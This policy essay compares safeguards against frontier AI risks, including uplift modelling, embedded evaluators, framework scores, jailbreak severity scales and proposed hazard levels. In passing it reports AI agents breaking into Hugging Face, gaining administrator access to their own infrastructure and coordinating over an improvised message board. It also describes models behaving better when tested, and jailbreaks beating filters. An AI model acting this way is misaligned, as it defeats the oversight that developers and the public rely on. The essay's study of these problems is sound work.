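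The best reply to these objections is that a developer who releases a model has to guess anyway. A conclusion that the risk is "very low" depends on beliefs about how many people will try and how hard the filter is to beat, but critics can't see or correct those beliefs unless the developer states them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives tentative values partly to invite criticism of them. If a developer did the same, a biologist could object that novices give up sooner than the developer assumed, and anyone could then recalculate the risk. Clymer and colleagues put an interactive version of their model online so that people can do this.

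This is a good argument for publishing the calculation with wide ranges, but a much weaker one for letting a single number decide a release. If the plausible range runs from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit, the developer doesn't know whether it meets its own standard. It can then add an independent safeguard, or find out which input contributes most to the uncertainty and study that.

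### When the model itself is the danger

The uplift calculation does not apply to loss of control because it depends on a population of attackers who have limited patience and would have some chance of success without AI. When the model causes the harm by itself, there is no such population, and its copies don't make independent attempts. They share the same weights, so an input that makes one misbehave may affect them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also passed on what they had learned.

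*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists three arguments that a system won't do something harmful: it isn't able to, the safeguards would stop it, or it would choose not to. The misuse calculation combines measurements of ability and safeguards. As agents become very capable, the argument depends more on what they would choose. This is harder to test because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Clymer and colleagues' misuse case relies on the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which they can support by arguing that a model is unlikely to want to help novices build weapons. A developer worried about the model's own aims can't take that for granted.

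Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer instead defend four claims: that training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's control, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it while working inside the company, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. These claims are sensible, and evaluators can look for evidence against each, but nobody has a good way to turn them into a probability. A log with no incidents is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors covered everything the model did and would have recognised an incident.

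METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The pilot assessed each company as a whole instead of individual models, which makes sense when the risk depends on how employees use the agents and how closely anyone monitors them. METR considers periodic assessments like this much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release.

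### Outside testers and embedded assessments

Explicit guesses are easier to check only if somebody outside the company can see the evidence behind them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often got little technical information and had days rather than weeks to run their tests. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most evaluators could send prompts to a model and read its answers but could not examine its internal activity.

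The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The most basic level lets evaluators only prompt the model and gives them minimal information, which might suit a small update. The intermediate level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, for models with much greater abilities. The fullest level lets evaluators inspect and fine-tune the model, and suits cases where the release depends on their findings. With more access, an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, but companies can limit these risks with temporary accounts, records of what evaluators open, and secure rooms on site.

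Testing a finished model, even with full access, comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. After that incident, leaders of the large AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access.

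More than 100 researchers and other experts set out how companies should embed evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, control what they write, and be protected from retaliation. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could redact findings for a limited time, but only to protect certain interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

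Anthropic has gone furthest in some respects. It has given six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's and cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can still redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. The redactions may well be legitimate, and a redacted report is better than none, but other experts cannot check METR's reasoning as they could check a published uplift calculation.

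Accenture's tasks at Anthropic include testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Accenture makes money helping businesses adopt AI, so the two companies should disclose any other business they do together.

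OpenAI began its programme in November with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It may tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce has a narrower task and is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

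In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Such access matters for risk estimates because employees often know which safeguard has been failing or which team has an exemption.

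## What exists and what is missing for each kind of risk

A new safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons than the developer's existing safeguards do. Developers have many kinds of measures for some risks and hardly any for others.

| Risk | In use | Shown only in research or small trials | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Refusal training, filters, exemptions for verified researchers, some data filtering, screening of many DNA orders | Data filtering that withstands longer fine-tuning, removable modules for restricted subjects | Screening by every DNA company, open-weight models that stay safe under determined fine-tuning |
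| Cyberattack | Refusal training, filters, trusted access, staged release, free scans for maintainers | Machine-checked proofs for widely used software | Repairs that keep pace with discoveries, published tests of the vetting process |
| Loss of control | Training for good behaviour, containment, monitoring, central shutdown | Safety cases for training runs, embedded evaluations | A reliable test of what a model would choose to do, a brake outside the company's control |
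| Automated AI research | Monitoring of internal work, Anthropic's 14-day wait | Longer waits and caps on research computing, so far only in simulations | A binding limit on speed and a way to verify it |
| Theft of model weights | Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, approved software only | Isolated research environments | Protection against the most capable states |
| Manipulation | Usage rules, monitoring, action against influence campaigns | Ways to measure how persuasive a model is, but little that reduces it | A safeguard that can tell manipulation from honest argument |

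Protections against biological and chemical weapons are the most varied. An attacker needs the knowledge, a model willing to explain it, laboratory supplies and often synthetic DNA, and a separate measure can block each. There are fewer kinds of protection against cyberattacks, but developers can at least restrict the model while software owners fix the vulnerabilities.

Protection against the other four risks depends much more on the AI company itself, and for three of them it depends mostly on one kind of measure. Developers rely on security to protect weights from theft, on speed limits to address the risks of automated research, and on usage rules backed by monitoring to address manipulation. There are several layers of protection against loss of control, but one company runs them all, often on the same computers the model might take over. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator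 access to part of the infrastructure they ran on.

Some measures protect against several risks. Weight security supports all the others, because someone who steals the weights can remove most other safeguards. A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre slows down both a spy and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring inside the company can catch a misbehaving AI agent or a dishonest employee. These general measures are good investments, but a fault in one of them weakens protection against several risks at once.

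Refusal training also covers several risks, though weakly. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have only about a 7% chance. A safeguard can therefore look strong when tested with single attempts and still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly.

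The available mitigations differ most between risks when a model's weights are public or stolen. Filters, monitoring, trusted access and shutdown then stop working. Filtered training data and DNA screening still help against biological weapons, and patched software still helps against cyberattacks. Very few mitigations remain against manipulation or automated research. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, three Chinese developers of open-weight models.

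### Manipulation

Manipulation, for instance to sway an election, can come from a model's customers or from whoever controls the model, and the two need different mitigations. Customers can ask a model for persuasive messages, so the developer can look for those who run large campaigns through networks of fake accounts. Covertly persuading a chatbot's own users requires control over the chatbot, so the manipulator is usually the company that runs it or someone who has tampered with it. Monitoring customers won't reveal this kind of manipulation. Anthropic's prototype for proving which weights produced an answer might expose tampering, but only an outside audit could check on the company itself.

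Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. The company runs early tests to see whether a model is approaching the threshold. If it is, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case before its public release, and someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

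The mitigations are general ones: further safety training, monitoring, and security for the weights. Google may decide on the details only when a model reaches the threshold. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, meant to catch significant but less extreme risks, for weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). It did not add one for manipulation. Google has promised to test for manipulation and respond to it, but has not described a safeguard designed for it.

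OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework. The remaining tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to a comparison by the software company Future AGI (2026). Persuasion is not among the framework's secondary research categories either. OpenAI instead addresses it through usage rules that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations that use its products.

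There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Threshold policies are best suited to abilities that could enable a single catastrophe, whereas the harm from persuasion usually builds up over many conversations, most of them lawful. The same skill helps charities raise money and doctors encourage vaccination. A classifier can recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but a request for a moving speech about immigration looks the same whether a candidate or a foreign intelligence service sends it. Data filtering won't help either, because a model learns to persuade from ordinary writing.

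These are good reasons to think that manipulation needs different safeguards, but not to stop tracking it. Google already tests its models for the ability to manipulate people, so OpenAI could do the same before a good safeguard exists. The two companies may apply fairly similar protections today, but Google's policy requires it to notice when the ability becomes dangerous and to justify releasing the model, while OpenAI's does not. The European Union's Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

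### How twelve company frameworks score

Company policies are much vaguer about loss of control than about misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For mitigations against loss of control, the median was 6%, OpenAI scored highest at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less.

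Companies lost points mainly because they described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe, without explaining how. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to the most dangerous models. OpenAI described how a safe model should behave but set no measurable standard for that behavior.

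Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this vagueness may reflect reasonable uncertainty about which mitigations will work. A company that promised a precise method today might promise the wrong one. But they add that the vagueness leaves outsiders with no way to judge whether the company is prepared.

The 6% also covers only processes that give positive evidence that a model is safe even if the barriers around it fail. Stelling and colleagues scored the barriers separately, under a heading that covers both theft and a model's own attempts to escape. Scores there were much higher, up to 74% for Amazon, which names the encryption standards it uses. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams did better because they could borrow methods from ordinary cybersecurity.

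A written policy is also an unreliable guide to what a company does. OpenAI's policy scored highest on loss of control, yet the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The scores also don't reflect the offline training, wider monitoring and Control Room that OpenAI has introduced since then.

The study is most useful for distinguishing measures that companies have not adopted from measures that nobody has invented. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which includes risk committees and internal audit, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better governance may mostly require companies to adopt existing practices, while better risk analysis may require new methods.

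Some of the missing analysis looks achievable now. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since disclosed one such figure, its planning limit on how often a universal jailbreak might be public. Other developers could do the same without a scientific advance.

### How developers of agents handle the risks

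Many companies build products on frontier models and have to control agents too. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for customers or coworkers. Each developer drew a diagram with one risk in the middle. On one side they put its possible causes and the controls meant to prevent them, and on the other its consequences and the controls meant to limit them.

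The developers worried most about failures that would spoil the product. Nineteen mentioned inaccuracy, partly because errors accumulate during a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Ten worried that the systems their agents could reach would be attacked or damaged. A cybersecurity team had flagged one agent for trying to delete a root folder, which contains all the others.

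Developers had few mature controls for agents. They required human approval, narrowed the agent's permissions, checked its output, or gave it simpler tasks. Such controls often work by taking away the independence that makes the agent useful, so developers have a reason to loosen them. Developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether their controls worked.

All the participants worked for one company and were building products rather than training frontier models, so the study can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic staff behave. It suggests that frontier developers should not count on their customers to contain a misbehaving agent. Controls supplied with the model, such as a log of every action and a tested way to undo each one, would help customers who lack the time and expertise to build their own.

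### Research and shared work among companies

Measures can be missing for different reasons. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists lack consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but have not done it well. Testing what a model would choose to do is an example of the first kind, while getting every DNA company to screen its orders is mostly an example of the third.

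The scientific problems need more work than companies are doing alone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, examines training data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release evaluations. It includes evaluations because they influence the conditions of a release and the design of the other safeguards. For each practice, it reviews the evidence and limitations and sets priorities for research and collaboration.

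The results so far suggest some priorities, such as testing thorough data filtering on larger models, publishing error rates for monitors, and sending fake customers to test identity checks. GovAI's report covers weapons and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the risks that already have the most measures. Automated research and manipulation need the same work.

Public money for such research is modest. The AI Security Institute has teams working on misuse and on loss of control, and its Challenge Fund offers academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000. A grant of that size would help a small laboratory, but testing data filtering on a frontier model would cost far more, so a developer would probably have to run the test or donate the computing power.

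Companies can also share the work. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Severity depends on how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily people can use it.

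A common scale for rating jailbreaks would help because companies currently count different things. Anthropic alone has sometimes counted universal jailbreaks and sometimes a broader class of serious vulnerabilities. If another company reports two "critical" jailbreaks, nobody can tell whether its filter is better or worse than Anthropic's. Shared ratings would also help a company decide which of a competitor's jailbreaks to test first on its own models, and they carry less legal risk than an agreement to delay. But a jailbreak scale does little to address theft or a model that misbehaves without being jailbroken.

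### The EU Code's list of mitigations

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a list of mitigations to consider. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must restrict the model or keep it off the market, and must improve its mitigations and reassess the risk.

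Most of the Code's examples are familiar, such as cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. The Code also suggests tools that would help other organisations reduce the risks, and ways for AI agents to identify themselves and communicate safely. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised shows why safe communication matters.

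Techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour are well beyond current practice. Such a guarantee might be that an agent has less than a one in a million chance of taking a catastrophic action during a task. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence through testing alone would require about three million tasks without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

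A mathematical proof could in principle give stronger assurance, as it does for software that must never crash. But a crash has an exact definition, and nobody has precisely defined a catastrophic action by an agent with internet access. The first proofs may cover narrow components, such as showing that a sandbox never sends data to a forbidden address.

Mentioning quantitative guarantees in the Code is still sensible, because a company will know that developing one counts towards compliance, which gives it some reason to invest. The Code's weakness is that it leaves most of the choice to the company. The measure that contains the list requires mitigations "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", so two companies with equally dangerous models could adopt very different protections and both believe that they comply.

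### Matching safeguards to hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short American policy document with no named author, would leave companies less choice. It proposes that the US government define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. It bases this idea on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take according to how dangerous its pathogens are.

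The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards match the hazard. The proposal also includes penalties for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks.

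A company has an incentive to conclude that its own model has not crossed a threshold, and a public scale would make that incentive matter less. A government agency does not have that incentive, though it may have others, such as wanting its country's companies to stay ahead.

The comparison with pathogens is imperfect. A virus stays about as dangerous from year to year, but a model becomes more dangerous when somebody fine-tunes it or gives it better tools, so examiners would have to reassess the same model repeatedly. Biosafety levels also specify equipment that people know how to build. For the highest AI hazard levels, the required safeguard might not exist, and the rule would amount to a ban until someone invented it. That may be the right result, but legislators should choose it openly.

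Six months is also very short. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a blueprint for federal AI rules because its most important requirements relied on methods that did not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The institute expected these methods to take years to develop. A first version of the scale could cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which have better tests, and treat loss of control more provisionally.

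The planned levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, but not manipulation or automated AI research. The proposal also gives examiners no explicit power to stop a training run. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a power to stop, of enforceable containment during training, and of stronger safeguards before an irreversible release. A hazard scale would be especially useful for open-weight releases, the clearest example of an irreversible release, because examiners can't correct a mistake afterwards.

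### Whether more options let companies choose the cheapest

A longer list of mitigations could make it easier for a company to choose the least expensive one and claim to have acted. Some evidence supports this worry. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed hesitated over mitigations that reduced a product's value, delayed its release or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. Google's policy lets the company consider whether other public models with similar capabilities have few mitigations, since its own release would then probably add little risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company lowering its standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

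In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to add stricter rules. More mitigations would not satisfy these groups, because their complaint is about who decides how much protection is enough.

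The objection to cheap mitigations is right only when the cheaper measure reduces the risk less and nobody outside the company can tell. If two measures reduce a risk equally, a developer should choose the cheaper one and spend the difference on something else. Competitors are also more likely to copy a cheap measure, such as Anthropic's newer filters.

How a rule is written therefore matters more than how many options it allows. A company can meet a requirement for "at least two safeguards" by training two classifiers on the same examples, even though one attack may get past both. If the rule instead requires the company to remove 95% of the uplift, and an independent tester checks the result, the company can still look for the cheapest combination of safeguards that works. The uplift calculation is uncertain, but it is good enough for comparisons like this.

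Loss of control and manipulation are harder to regulate in this way, because nobody can yet measure the results well enough to enforce rules about them. For these risks, rules should require specific measures, such as monitoring every internal use of a frontier model that has tools and testing each new model's persuasiveness before release. Some of these measures will prove wasteful, so a regulator should accept a cheaper substitute once a company has shown that it works as well.
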